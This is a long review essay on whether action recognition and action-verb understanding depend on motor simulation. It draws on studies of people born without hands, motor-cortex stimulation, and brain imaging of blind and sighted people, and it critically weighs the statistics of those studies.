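In the 1990s, Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues in Parma found cells in the brains of macaque monkeys that fire when the monkey grasps something and also when it watches someone else do so. These mirror neurons led them to the direct-matching hypothesis, which they published in 2001. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) divide the hypothesis into two steps. First, the observer's brain automatically turns the movement he sees into the motor commands he would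 use to make it himself. Second, he knows what the other person is doing because he knows what he himself is doing when he carries out those commands.

The first step is motor simulation, in which the observer's motor system covertly imitates an observed movement. The body part that carries out an action is called an effector. The simulation is effector-specific if it uses the same body part as the actor, for example if the observer's brain prepares a wave of the observer's own hand at the sight of somebody waving.

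Rizzolatti and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia accepted that an observer without the right motor commands might still recognise an action by sight, but held that only direct matching lets the observer understand it immediately, without any reasoning. The hypothesis therefore predicts that people born without hands will be slower or less accurate at recognising hand actions, or will need to see more of each action, but will have no such trouble with kicking or jumping.

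Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia pointed to brain-damaged patients who can no longer recognise familiar actions. But the damage usually extends beyond the motor system, as Vannuscorps and Caramazza note, and other patients recognise actions well although they have trouble performing them. One patient, J.R., gradually lost tissue in the brain regions that control movement, but over three years still recognised actions as quickly and accurately as other people. J.R. could have relied on memories of a lifetime of hand movements, which people born without hands don't have. Their motor cortex doesn't seem to represent the missing hands either, because neighbouring body parts take over that part of the cortex.

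Nearly all the behavioural research on how people born without hands recognise actions comes from Vannuscorps, Caramazza and their colleagues. Caramazza and Bradford Mahon developed the theory that concepts are abstract symbols, so Caramazza had a stake in the results.

### Left hands and right hands

In the hand laterality task, people see a drawing of a hand turned to some angle and say whether it is a left or a right hand. They take longer when the position would be awkward for their own hand. For example, a hand turns more easily towards the middle of the body than away from it, and people identify hands turned inwards faster. Right-handers also tend to be quicker with right hands, as Ostarek and Bottini mention. Psychologists took these results to mean that people solve the task by imagining their own hand moving into the position in the drawing.

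Vannuscorps, Pillon and Andres (2012), in *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task*, asked D.C., a 51-year-old man with a master's degree in psychology, to judge whether drawings showed left or right hands. The drug thalidomide had damaged his limbs before birth, leaving him with two fingers on a shortened right arm and no left arm. Seven typical men of similar age and education did the same task. Each participant saw 56 drawings five times, with each hand shown in four views and at seven angles.

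| | D.C. | Typical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 97% | 91% |
| Average response time | 1,237 ms | 1,277 ms |
| Hands turned inwards | 1,205 ms | 1,191 ms |
| Hands turned outwards | 1,378 ms | 1,345 ms |
| Correlation of response time with awkwardness | 0.52 | 0.55 |

D.C. did at least as well as the others, and awkward positions slowed him down about as much. In his case the difference between inward and outward positions fell just short of statistical significance.

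People see awkward positions less often, so D.C. might just have been slower with unfamiliar pictures. To check this, the team asked 25 students and D.C. to rate how often they saw a hand in each position. Familiarity did not predict his response times, and controlling for it left their correlation with awkwardness almost unchanged, at 0.51. He doesn't seem to have imagined turning his feet instead, since he was about 275 milliseconds faster with drawings of hands than with drawings of feet.

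Vannuscorps and colleagues suggest that the visual system itself takes account of how bodies can move. D.C. could have learned how far a wrist can turn by watching other people.

### Phantom hands

Some people born without a limb can still feel it. A.Z., who was born with stumps for arms and no feet, had vivid phantom hands that she could move at will. C.L., who was also born without hands, had no phantom sensations.

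Funk, Shiffrar and Brugger tested both of them with an illusion of movement in *Hand movement observation by individuals born without hands* (2005). If a picture of an object jumps between two places, people see the object travel along the shortest path. If the picture shows a hand, and a real hand could not take that path, people may see it take a longer one. A.Z. saw what people with hands see, but C.L. did not. The researchers concluded that phantom experience affects how people see limbs. In 2008, Funk and Brugger showed both participants drawings of hands. Awkward hand positions slowed A.Z.'s responses but not C.L.'s.

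These results could be evidence for motor simulation. A.Z.'s brain may have contained a working representation of hands, although she had never had any, and she may have used it to imagine turning them. C.L. would then have had no such representation to use.

D.C. doesn't fit this explanation, because awkward positions slowed him although he had never had phantom sensations. Vannuscorps and colleagues think C.L.'s test may have been too limited to reveal the effect. It used only four angles and showed only the palm and the back of the hand, views that often fail to produce the effect even in people with hands. Only three of their own seven typical participants showed the expected pattern for the palm, and the group did not show it for the back. This is a reasonable explanation of C.L.'s responses to the drawings, but it doesn't explain why C.L. had also seen the illusion differently in 2005.

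D.C. still had part of an arm and two fingers, so he had some experience of moving an upper limb. Vannuscorps and Caramazza therefore tested P.M., a 27-year-old woman with no arms or hands and no history of phantom sensations, in *Typical biomechanical bias in the perception of congenitally absent hands*. She took an average of 1,549 milliseconds to respond to hands turned inwards and 2,166 to hands turned outwards, and made more mistakes on hands turned outwards. Her response times correlated with the awkwardness of the hand positions at 0.74 after allowing for familiarity. She is unlikely to have imagined using her feet, because a hand can turn inwards by 180 degrees in one of these positions and a foot by only about 30.

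P.M. may still have reached her answers differently from people with hands. On the usual account, people first judge from a hand's shape whether it is left or right, then check by imagining their own hand in that position. The checking step would explain why movement disorders can slow people down on the task. But since P.M. could have done only the first step and still showed the effect of awkwardness, that effect alone isn't enough to show that other people check.

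### The eight participants

Vannuscorps and Caramazza later tested how well eight people recognised actions. The papers describe all of them as born without upper limbs, but four had at least some fingers.

| Person | Sex and age | Upper limbs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | man, 52 | right arm of about 12 cm with a two-fingered hand; no left arm |
| 2 | woman, 47 | arms of about 30 cm, both hands with missing or undersized fingers |
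| 3 | woman, 49 | typical, working hands a few centimetres below the shoulders |
| 4 | woman, 27 | none |
| 5 | man, 37 | no right arm; left arm of about 15 cm without a hand |
| 6 | man, 60 | none |
| 7 | man, 58 | none |
| 8 | woman, 60 | two rigid fingers on a segment of about 15 cm below the shoulder |

Person 4 also had a shortened right leg, and person 8 had no legs. None of the eight reported phantom limbs. D.C. is probably person 1 and P.M. is probably person 4, judging by their ages and limbs, so the findings about the group are not fully independent of the earlier findings.

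Person 3 is the hardest to fit into the argument because she has working hands, so her brain could presumably simulate many finger movements, though not the swing of a whole arm. Persons 4 to 7, who have no hands or fingers, provide a stricter test of direct matching.

### Eight experiments

In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Vannuscorps and Caramazza report eight experiments with the first five people in the table. Despite some variation, these five perceived, anticipated, understood and remembered arm and hand actions as efficiently as typical participants. *Motor simulation does not underlie action perception* (2015), an earlier conference abstract on the work, reports that they were also as fast.

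The researchers also looked for an error that psychologists had treated as a sign of simulation. When a moving object suddenly disappears, people usually think it got slightly further than it did. According to *Predictive Extrapolation of Observed Body Movements* (2022), this error is smaller when the object is an arm that is moving away from the body and could not have continued on the same path. The people born without hands made the same error, but only when the arm could have reached the imagined position comfortably.

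Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2017) found in *Typical predictive eye movements during action observation without effector-specific motor simulation* that people born without hands also watch actions in the usual way. People who watch someone reach for a cup tend to look at the cup before the hand gets there. If they did this by simulating the reach, people who can't simulate it should look later.

The results varied more for point-light animations, which reduce a moving person to dots at the main joints. In earlier tests, D.C. had recognised hand actions in ordinary films, photographs and mime as quickly and accurately as other people, but had trouble when he could see only dots. In the 2016 study, three of the five people recognised clearly fewer upper-limb than lower-limb actions from dots, compared with typical participants. The other two did slightly better with upper-limb actions.

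Vannuscorps and Caramazza initially took those two people's results as proof that people can interpret even very poor displays by vision alone. They later reanalysed the data and found that about 30 per cent of typical people would have an even larger advantage for upper-limb actions than those two had. The two might therefore have done better still if they had been able to simulate the actions, so the researchers decided to test more people.

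### Films and dots

The 2023 study compared all eight people with 27 typical participants. In the first task, an actress mimed 20 hand actions, such as cutting with scissors. Participants saw each film in 14 versions, which ranged from the first third of a second to about two and a half seconds. After each version, they said what they thought she was doing. The score was the first version from which a participant got the action right and kept getting it right. This task can reveal small differences, because a person who needs to see slightly more of the movement will need a longer version.

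The second task used five-second animations of 12 dots. Vannuscorps and Caramazza had chosen the actions by showing animations to other typical viewers, with and without the four dots at the elbows and wrists. Removing those dots cut recognition of the 20 upper-limb actions, such as fishing, from 88 to 8 per cent, but hardly affected recognition of the 20 lower-limb actions, such as walking backwards. In the third task, participants watched an actor mime the same 20 upper-limb actions in full view.

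| Task | People born without hands | Typical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Version at which they recognised mimed hand actions (median) | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Upper-limb actions recognised from dots, out of 20 (median) | 10 | 14 |
| Lower-limb actions recognised from dots, out of 20 (median) | 18 | 17 |
| The same upper-limb actions in full view, out of 20 (mean) | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The two middle rows leave out person 8, who has no legs and so could not serve as her own comparison.

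Both groups needed about 0.9 seconds of film to recognise a mimed action. The data were six times as likely under the hypothesis that people born without hands were at least as good as the other group as under the hypothesis that they were worse (a Bayes factor of 6). Someone who initially gave each hypothesis a 50 per cent chance should now give the first about 86 per cent.

When actions were shown as dots, people born without hands had particular difficulty with upper-limb actions. The gap between their upper- and lower-limb scores was larger than the gap for typical participants, and a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (Bayes factor 6.8). When Vannuscorps and Caramazza compared upper-limb scores alone, including person 8's, the Bayes factor was only 1.6, which is very weak evidence. The evidence for a deficit therefore comes mostly from the comparison with lower-limb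 actions.

Person 8 recognised fewer upper-limb and fewer lower-limb actions than typical participants, as one would expect if people have trouble recognising movements they can't make. But she is only one person, and a general difficulty with the dot displays would have produced the same result.

Upper-limb actions were harder for everyone, perhaps because recognising them depends so much on four dots. A general difficulty recognising actions from dots might therefore show up more clearly on upper-limb actions, even if it had nothing to do with arms. But people born without hands did slightly better than the comparison group on lower-limb actions, so there is no sign of such a difficulty there. Only Persons 6 to 8 took the tests remotely, but this shouldn't have affected upper-limb actions in particular.

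The eight people born without hands recognised every action in the films in full view, except that person 2 did not recognise playing golf. This shows that the actions themselves were familiar to them. Because the scores were so close to perfect, this task could not have detected a small disadvantage. The task with films of increasing length could have detected one, but it used different actions.

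### How simulation might help

Vannuscorps and Caramazza explain these results with a three-stage account of recognition. Suppose someone waves goodbye. In the first stage, the observer's visual system breaks the movement down into postures and motions, such as stretched fingers, a bent elbow and repeated side-to-side movement. In the second, it compares these with stored descriptions of known actions. In the third, once it has found a good match, the observer gains access to what he knows about the action, including why people do it and how long it usually takes.

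They call this process core action recognition. People can go through all three stages without having made the movement, provided they have seen it often enough to store a description. But if the person they are watching is partly hidden, does something unfamiliar or appears only as a dozen dots, they may not find a match and then have to work out what they are seeing.

They suggest two ways simulation could help with this. The observer could keep the movement in mind for longer by covertly repeating it, much as people silently repeat a telephone number. The simulated movement might also remind him of an action he knows how to perform. They compare this to pure alexia, a disorder in which people can no longer recognise letters by sight. Some patients trace a letter's shape and identify it from their own movement.

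*Impaired short-term memory for hand postures in individuals born without hands*, by Vannuscorps and Caramazza, provides some evidence for the first idea. Seven people born without hands and 19 typical participants saw two pictures of a pair of hands, one after the other. The hands were crossed or parallel, showed the palm or the back, and had either all the fingers or only the index finger stretched. After three seconds, participants saw a third picture and said whether it matched either of the first two. The people born without hands did clearly worse, by about 1.4 standard deviations according to the test statistic. They remembered black and white checked patterns as well as the others did, so their general visual memory seems normal.

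They were also ten years younger on average, so age is unlikely to explain the deficit. But the 2016 experiments had found no weakness in remembering actions. Perhaps people can remember familiar actions by name, which wouldn't work for an unnamed posture such as crossed hands with the index fingers stretched.

A defender of direct matching could argue that people born without hands simulate hand actions with their feet. Many use their feet for things other people do by hand, and brain imaging has found activity in areas for moving the mouth and legs when they watch hand actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza answer that this kind of simulation comes too late to explain recognition. A foot can't copy the movement of a hand playing the violin, so observers must recognise the purpose of the movement before they can simulate a foot movement with the same purpose. This is a good reply if recognition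 happens in one step, but if people first guess and then check, simulating a foot movement might still help them check.

### What a test of one person can miss

Some of the evidence comes from comparing one person at a time with a small typical group. The usual test is a modified *t*-test,

*t* = (*x* − *m*) / (*s*√((*n* + 1)/*n*))

where *x* is the person's score, *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the typical group, and *n* is the size of that group. For D.C.'s response times to drawings of hands, *x* was 1,237 milliseconds, *m* was 1,277, *s* was 345 and *n* was 7. This gives −0.11, so his speed was entirely ordinary. But the test would have counted him as slow only if he had averaged about two seconds, more than 700 milliseconds longer than the typical participants. He could have been a good deal slower than he was and still passed as normal.

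Vannuscorps and Caramazza estimate that this test has only about 60 per cent power to detect a deficit of two standard deviations. If a lack of hands slowed people down that much, the test would miss about four in ten of them, and the chance of it missing all five people would be roughly 0.4⁵, or 1 per cent. With 27 typical participants, the test would detect a smaller deficit, of one standard deviation, in only about a quarter of cases, so it would miss all five people about a quarter of the time.

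The earlier studies make a large, general loss of speed unlikely but don't rule out a modest one. Vannuscorps and Caramazza accept this, and add that simulation might also reduce the effort of recognition, which they don't think anyone has tested. The 2023 result with mimed actions is stronger because it compares whole groups and gives positive evidence of equal performance. But participants could take as long as they liked to answer, so the experiment measures how much of an action people need to see, not how quickly or easily they recognise it.

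### Could vision have compensated?

People born without hands may recognise hand actions well because a lifetime without hands has made their vision unusually good at it. People with hands might normally use simulation for the same task, in which case the results would show how flexible the brain is but not how most people recognise actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza acknowledge that their findings don't rule out this possibility.

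Vannuscorps and Caramazza reply that patients who developed movement disorders as adults can also recognise actions efficiently, although they grew up able to use their hands. People born without hands also perform tasks much as others do and make the same error about moving arms, and imaging suggests that they use the same brain network. Finally, Vannuscorps and Caramazza think it simpler to suppose that people born with and without hands both recognise actions by sight, and they know of no experiment that would justify the more complicated explanation.

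Some experiments seem to show that people with hands rely on simulation. Their recognition of actions can change when they move at the same time, or when researchers stimulate their motor cortex with magnetic pulses. But the effect of a pulse can spread to connected visual areas, and moving a limb also sends signals to brain areas involved in perceiving it. These experiments may therefore have disturbed vision as well as simulation.

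The argument from simplicity was stronger before the 2023 study. If people with hands use simulation to make sense of moving dots, they may well use it a little at other times too. Vannuscorps and Caramazza assume that when both sight and simulation are available, only the more efficient one affects performance. This would explain why people with hands have no advantage with ordinary films, but the researchers adopted the assumption because their results seemed to require it.

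The same question arises with faces. Some people born with facial paralysis recognise expressions as well as anyone, although they have never been able to smile or frown. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* treats their ability as proof that vision can be enough to recognise expressions, but allows that their vision may have compensated for the paralysis.

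### How far normal understanding extends

As far as these tests can show, people born without hands recognise familiar actions in plain view as well as people with hands do. They can also use fine details of a movement to judge an actor's state of mind or what will happen next. These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that observers must be able to make a movement to understand it efficiently.

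The difficulty with dots fits a weaker embodied theory, in which people's own movements help them recognise actions when sight provides too little information. It doesn't prove that simulation explains the difference, because people with arms have also spent their lives watching their own arms move, which could help them interpret four dots at the elbows and wrists.

People rarely need to recognise an action from 12 dots, so the deficit may matter little in daily life. Vannuscorps and Caramazza expect it to appear in other situations, such as when an action is unfamiliar or partly hidden, but say researchers still have to test this with real scenes. They cite a study of people born with one atypical hand, who had unusual difficulty telling left hands from right hands when the postures were complex. They also cite patients with paralysis on one side or in the legs who struggle with dot displays.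 Researchers had taken these patients' difficulties as evidence that the motor system contributes to recognition in general. But the people born without hands had trouble only with the dot displays, so the patients might also have done well with ordinary films.

Most of these tests measure whether people can say what an action is. Rizzolatti and Sinigaglia claimed that direct matching gives an observer a deeper understanding of an action than its visual features alone. Naming an action is a poor test of that depth. A man who has never held a hammer may recognise hammering immediately without knowing how the handle jars the wrist. Whether he needs to know that to understand the verb "hammer" is a separate question.

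## How people born without hands understand verbs for actions they have never performed

Someone who reads the verb "hammer" must supply the hand, the tool and the nail from what they know, while someone who watches hammering can see all three.

People who have used a hammer have a motor representation of hammering, which is what their motor system has learned about gripping the handle, coordinating the muscles and judging the force. On a strong embodied theory, this representation is part of what the verb "hammer" means, so someone who has never hammered lacks that part of the meaning.

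### Lick, pick and kick

The best-known evidence for this view comes from brain scans. In *Somatotopic Representation of Action Words in Human Motor and Premotor Cortex*, Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller (2004) scanned 14 right-handed people as they read words. There were 50 words each for movements of the face, arm and leg, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". They also scanned the participants moving their tongue, fingers and feet, since different areas of the motor cortex control different body parts.

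Arm words activated some of the same brain areas as finger movements, and leg words some of the same areas as foot movements. Face words activated an area next to the one for tongue movements, but the two did not overlap, perhaps because words such as "bite" involve the jaw more than the tongue. Participants didn't know what the experiment was about and were told to keep still, so reading the words seems to be enough to cause the activity.

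The scans don't show whether the activity helps the reader understand the word. A reader may understand "kick" first and think of kicking afterwards, much as someone who reads about lemons may start to salivate, although saliva isn't part of the word's meaning. The same doubt applies to experiments in which reading an action word slows a conflicting movement.

### Left-handers and right-handers

If people simulate their own actions when they read verbs, their brain activity should depend on how they perform those actions. Each side of the brain controls the opposite hand, so reading "throw" should activate opposite sides in right- and left-handers. *Body-Specific Representations of Action Verbs* (Willems, Hagoort and Casasanto, 2010) reported such a difference in premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movements.

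In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Casasanto, Willems and Hagoort (2009) tested this by scanning 16 left-handers and 16 right-handers as they read 96 Dutch verbs. Half the verbs were for hand actions and half were for other actions, such as "kneel" and "giggle". Participants occasionally had to say whether the last item was a real word. Compared with the other verbs, hand verbs activated the left premotor cortex more in right-handers and the right premotor cortex more in left-handers. Watching other people can't easily explain this difference, because left- and right-handers see about the same mixture of left- and right-handed actions.

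The evidence is fairly weak. The difference between the groups was just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04) in small regions that the researchers located separately for each person. It was not significant (*p* = 0.12) when they included all the premotor tissue that responded to hand verbs, and it did not appear in primary motor cortex, which controls movement more directly. According to the review *The Body of Evidence*, Hauk and Pulvermüller later found that verbs for one-handed actions activated the left motor cortex in both groups.

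In *Hand specific representations in language comprehension* (Moody-Triantis, Humphreys and Gennari, 2014), right-handed participants read sentences about left- or right-handed actions and also carried out the same actions. Their brain activity during reading did not match the hand-specific patterns that appeared when they moved.

Even a solid difference in premotor activity between left- and right-handers would not show whether that activity is necessary for understanding verbs. A left-hander might understand "throw" in some other way and only then imagine throwing, presumably with his left hand. Casasanto and colleagues accept that scans can't show whether the activity is necessary. They also suggest that someone who has never used chopsticks could understand a sentence about them by simulating what he has seen others do, with help from similar actions such as holding a pencil. They leave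 open whether he would understand it as completely as someone who eats with chopsticks every day.

### Magnetic pulses and damaged brains

Researchers can test whether motor activity contributes to understanding by interfering with that activity, using magnetic pulses or weak electric currents applied through the scalp. Solana and Santiago (2022), in *Does the involvement of motor cortex in embodied language comprehension stand on solid ground?*, found 43 such studies, 40 of which supported the embodied view.

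Studies disagree about how action language and the motor system affect each other. In one influential experiment, hearing sentences about hand actions weakened the response of hand muscles to a magnetic pulse. In a later replication with more statistical power, the sentences strengthened that response. Another team found that stimulating the motor cortex affected people's responses to action verbs when they imagined doing the actions, but not when they read the verbs silently or judged how common the verbs were.

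Solana and Santiago tested how reliable the results were by examining the *p*-values below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. If there is no real effect, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. If there is one and the studies are large enough to detect it, most of the values should be close to 0. From the distribution, they estimated that the studies had less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, so no more than about 13 of the 43 studies should have found one. The large number of positive results therefore suggests that journals published successes while failures went unpublished. The next year, in *Worse than expected*, Solana and Santiago reanalysed these studies with another method.

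Many patients with diseases that affect movement, such as Parkinson's, have trouble naming or understanding pictures of actions. As with action recognition, damage outside the motor system could be the cause. Some patients with extensive damage to the motor system still score normally on such tests, but most of the tests had no time limit, so the damage may still have slowed them.

### Writing and shovelling

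People born without hands allow a cleaner comparison, because they can perform some everyday actions but have never performed others. In *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2019) tested two people with severely reduced upper limbs. One was evidently D.C., the man with two fingers who had judged drawings of hands. He writes, types and eats with his feet but can't use a hammer or a saw. The other, a woman with short arms, incomplete hands and normal shoulder joints, drives a car but can't use a needle or a shovel.

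The researchers started with 539 French verbs and had other people rate how much each action involves the arms and hands, and how easily it brings an image to mind. They kept 177 verbs that scored high on both scales and 121 that scored low on both. Participants saw these verbs one at a time and decided as fast as they could whether each was concrete or abstract. The instructions defined a concrete action as one that involves body movements and can be perceived when someone does it, such as running or yawning, and gave thinking and hoping as examples of abstract actions.

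Afterwards, everyone went through the concrete verbs again and said which of the actions they had ever performed. The researchers compared the man with nine typical participants and the woman with 11. They analysed only the concrete verbs for actions that everyone in the relevant comparison group had performed. The man had performed 116 of these actions, some with his feet, and had never performed the other 40. For the woman, the numbers were 130 and 28.

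### Measuring the advantage

Because participants can answer faster by being careless, Vannuscorps and Caramazza used a score that combines speed and accuracy. They divided each person's average response time for correct answers by the proportion of answers that were correct. A lower score means more efficient performance.

| Person and verbs | Response time | Correct | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
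| Born without hands, performed | 760 ms | 95% | 800 ms |
| Born without hands, never performed | 810 ms | 90% | 900 ms |
| Typical, same first set of verbs | 720 ms | 96% | 750 ms |
| Typical, same second set of verbs | 752 ms | 94% | 800 ms |

The person born without hands is 100 milliseconds faster on verbs for actions he has performed than on verbs for actions he hasn't. The typical participant has performed all the actions but is still 50 milliseconds faster on the first group of verbs, so those verbs must be easier for some other reason. Only the remaining 50 milliseconds could come from the lack of experience of the person born without hands.

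Comparing the two sets within each person also controls for differences in overall speed, which was essential because the two people with reduced limbs answered aloud while the others pressed keys.

The typical participants are needed as a baseline because the verbs for actions D.C. has never performed also tend to be rarer. They appeared 1.3 times per million words on average, compared with 8.3 times for the verbs for actions he had performed, though the frequencies varied so widely that the difference was not significant. Vannuscorps and Caramazza write that the sets did not differ in how easily people could picture the actions, but their table shows that, for both participants, the actions they had performed were slightly but significantly easier to picture. Since the typical participants judged the same verbs, this difference should also increase their advantage on the verbs for those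 actions.

Neither the man nor the woman stood out. Five of the nine typical participants had a larger advantage than the man for verbs for actions he had performed, and five of the 11 had a larger advantage than the woman. The researchers estimated that 64 per cent of typical people would have a larger advantage than the man, and 33 per cent would have a larger advantage than the woman. If performing an action made a big difference to understanding its verb, both figures should be close to zero.

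Vannuscorps and Caramazza conclude that motor representations are not part of action concepts, "or at least not an important part". In their view, knowledge of shovelling, such as its purpose, its tool and how long it takes, is abstract information that people can get by shovelling or in other ways.

### How much the result can bear

The estimates are very uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals of 27 to 92 per cent for the man and 4 to 75 per cent for the woman. At the low end of her interval, the woman would have a larger advantage than 96 per cent of typical people, roughly as expected if performing an action helped. The man's result is harder to reconcile with a large benefit, but it comes from only one person.

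These intervals account for the small number of typical participants but not for chance variation in the two people's answers. With only 28 verbs in the woman's smaller set, one mistake would raise a score from 850 to 881 milliseconds.

It is also unclear how much of a verb's meaning people need for this task. To classify "shovelling" as concrete, they need to know that it is something people do with their bodies, but not how it differs from digging or why it makes your back ache. The instructions also directed participants' attention to what an onlooker can perceive, and both of these participants had presumably seen people shovel.

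Vannuscorps and Caramazza defend the task on two grounds. First, Andres and colleagues showed in 2015 that people retrieve motor representations during this task, while they are working out what a verb means. If that activity mattered for the answer, people who lacked the representations should have performed worse on it. Second, Pexman and colleagues found that people decide faster about words they associate with many features, and that this effect was larger when they judged concreteness than when they decided whether something is a bird or is alive.

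Vannuscorps and Caramazza add that their own participants answered faster for verbs that were easier to picture, which they take as proof that the task was sensitive to rich meanings. This argument is less convincing. The analysis included the abstract verbs, as the number of verbs in it shows, and the researchers had chosen verbs that were either easy or hard to picture, with none in between. The effect may therefore be largely because people say "concrete" faster than "abstract". It doesn't show that the task could detect a small difference between "write" and "shovel".

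The two participants may also have had more motor representations than the argument allows. The researchers say that people born without upper limbs have no representations of upper-limb movements that they could combine into new ones by watching others. But the man has two fingers and the woman has working shoulders, so either might piece together some idea of an unfamiliar action from familiar movements, as in the chopsticks example. Asking only whether people have ever performed an action also ignores how much they have practised it. Many typical participants may have shovelled only a few times, and if so, they had little motor experience to add to their understanding of the verb.

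The study therefore provides no evidence that people must have performed an action to understand its verb well enough for a quick decision. It is much weaker evidence that motor experience adds nothing to the verb's meaning for people who have performed the action.

### Turning off the light

Later experiments have tried to answer that second question by disrupting the motor cortex of people with hands during a more demanding task. In *No support for a causal role of primary motor cortex in construing meaning from language*, Solana, Escámez and colleagues (2024) gave participants descriptions of actions, such as "turning off the light", and had them choose between a concrete interpretation, such as "flipping a switch", and a more abstract one. If the motor cortex supplies the bodily part of the meaning, disrupting it might change which interpretation people prefer.

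The researchers applied repeated magnetic pulses to primary motor cortex before the task. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to keep adjusting an analysis until it shows an effect. A conference abstract, *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of primary motor cortex does not change meaning construction*, reports strong evidence against an effect. Further checks indicated that the pulses had inhibited the motor cortex, that the task was valid and that the experiment could have detected a small effect.

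This is better evidence than most of the earlier stimulation studies provide, but it concerns only one part of the motor system. CIMCYC, the research centre in Granada where Solana works, notes that other motor regions still need testing. Premotor cortex is an obvious candidate, since left- and right-handers had differed there. The question isn't settled for primary motor cortex either. *Does the Motor System Play a Causal Role In Action Language Comprehension?* (Solana, Binney and colleagues, 2026), a convention presentation, describes plans for a joint test in several laboratories.

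Researchers could also give people born without hands a more demanding task, rating how similar verbs are in meaning. Such ratings showed that blind people distinguish "peek" from "stare" much as sighted people do. They could also show whether people who have never been able to use a needle distinguish "sew", "darn" and "embroider" as finely as people who have done all three.

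## What brain imaging shows in both groups

Blind and sighted people can give the same similarity ratings but reach them in different ways. Researchers scan both groups to see whether the same brain areas are active, and whether activity in those areas reflects the same distinctions.

### What a scan can show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The simplest analysis compares a region's average activity in two conditions, such as hearing the names of animals and hearing the names of places. Pattern analysis looks at how the activity varies from voxel to voxel. Suppose a region has two voxels, with activity levels of 3 and 1 for animals and 1 and 3 for places. The average is 2 for both, so the simple analysis finds no difference. But a program called a classifier, trained on the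 patterns in some of the scans, could tell from the remaining scans which kind of word the person heard. If it is right more often than chance, the region's activity contains information about the difference between animals and places. Researchers can also measure how different the patterns are for every pair of words and correlate those differences with people's ratings of the words.

Both methods show where in the brain a distinction appears, but not whether understanding depends on that region or what form the information takes. A region might distinguish "crow" from "barn" by how they look or by whether each is alive.

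### Verbs of running, thinking and sparkling

Hearing or reading action verbs activates part of the left middle temporal gyrus, a fold on the side of the brain. This part is close to areas that respond to visible movement, so many researchers concluded that it stores what actions look like. Bedny, Caramazza and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Typical Neural Representations of Action Verbs Develop without Vision*, with 10 people born blind and 20 sighted people. Participants heard pairs of words and rated how similar their meanings were. The words included three kinds of verbs and three kinds of nouns, and other sighted people had rated how much visible motion each word conveys.

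If the region stores visual memories, it should be missing or altered in blind people. If it stores information about motion of any kind, it should respond more to action verbs than to thinking verbs. The results went against both predictions. The team found the region in nine of the 10 blind participants and 17 of the 20 sighted ones, with no difference in its size or position. In both groups it responded more to thinking verbs than to animal names, which convey much more motion, and no more to animal names than to speech played backwards. Among the verbs, those that convey the most motion produced the least activity.

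This makes it unlikely that blind people use the region to store how movement sounds or feels instead of how it looks. The evidence is a little weaker than it seems, because the blind group's result did not reach the usual threshold when the team compared verbs of thinking with animal names across the whole brain. That may be because the group was so small.

Bedny and colleagues conclude that the region holds abstract information about verbs, but they can't tell which kind. It might represent events, or respond to verbs because their meanings are more complex than those of nouns. It might also hold grammatical information, such as that "put" needs a person, a thing and a place. If it holds only grammatical information, its response in blind people is little evidence about whether they have the same concept of running as sighted people.

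Running is also a fairly easy case, because a blind person can run and can hear other people do it. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, by Miriam Hauptman, Giulia Elli, Rashi Pant and Marina Bedny, studies verbs of light. The team scanned 21 people born blind and 22 sighted people, all wearing blindfolds, as they rated pairs of words such as "to sparkle" and "to glow". Other pairs were verbs of sound, hand actions or mouth actions, or names of birds, mammals, natural places or man-made places. They trained a classifier on one set of words and tested it on another, so it couldn't succeed by relying on the sounds of particular words.

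The middle temporal region responded equally strongly to verbs of light in the blind and sighted groups, and the classifier distinguished the four kinds of verbs equally well in both. It could separate verbs of light from verbs of sound only in the blind group. If seeing had added something visual to the meaning of "sparkle" in this region, one would expect the opposite. The classifier's patterns of right and wrong answers were also similar in the two groups, with a correlation of 0.55. But that figure includes the right answers, so some of the similarity may only reflect better-than-chance accuracy in both groups.

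The two groups differed more clearly on animals. In both, the precuneus, on the inner surface where the brain's two halves face each other, was more active for animals than for places. The classifier could tell animals from places in both groups, but it did much better in the sighted group. Noisier scans of blind people can't easily explain this, since the classifier did equally well in both groups on verbs. The two groups' ratings had also agreed less on animals (a correlation of 0.70) than on places (0.86). Hauptman, Elli and colleagues regard this as a difference in how much people know about animals, not in how the brain organises that knowledge. They excluded one blind participant whose ratings differed sharply from the group's, which may make the two groups look slightly more alike than they are.

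If earlier researchers were wrong about the middle temporal region, averaging data across participants may have misled them. The region sits next to areas that respond to visible motion, and its exact position varies from person to person, so averaging can blend neighbouring regions into one. Hauptman, Elli and colleagues avoided this by locating the region in each participant separately.

The two groups also differed in the visual cortex, at the back of the brain. Words of every kind raised activity there above its resting level in blind people but not in sighted people. This is not the difference a theory of simulation would suggest, since verbs of light and names of animals had no special effect in the sighted group. Earlier studies had shown that the visual cortex of people born blind takes part in language.

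### "Rainbow", "red" and "freedom"

*Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* (Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues, 2018) examined brain activity when blind people hear words for things they cannot perceive, such as "rainbow". The researchers scanned 12 people born blind and 14 sighted people in two sessions. The words included pairs such as "rainbow" and "rain", "island" and "beach", and "red" and "square". Blind people can perceive the second thing in each pair by touch or hearing but have no sensory access to the first. The researchers checked that the two sets of words did not differ in familiarity, emotional tone or how early people learn them. They also included abstract words such as "freedom" and everyday objects such as "cup".

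In the blind group but not the sighted group, the upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe, near the front of the brain's side, responded more to words like "rainbow" than to words like "rain". The team located this area with data from the first session and confirmed the result with data from the second, which guards against mistaking a chance peak for a real effect. In both groups, nearby tissue that partly overlaps this area responded more to "freedom" than to "cup". So for a blind person, "red" has something in common with abstract words, as the review of research on abstract concepts had suggested.

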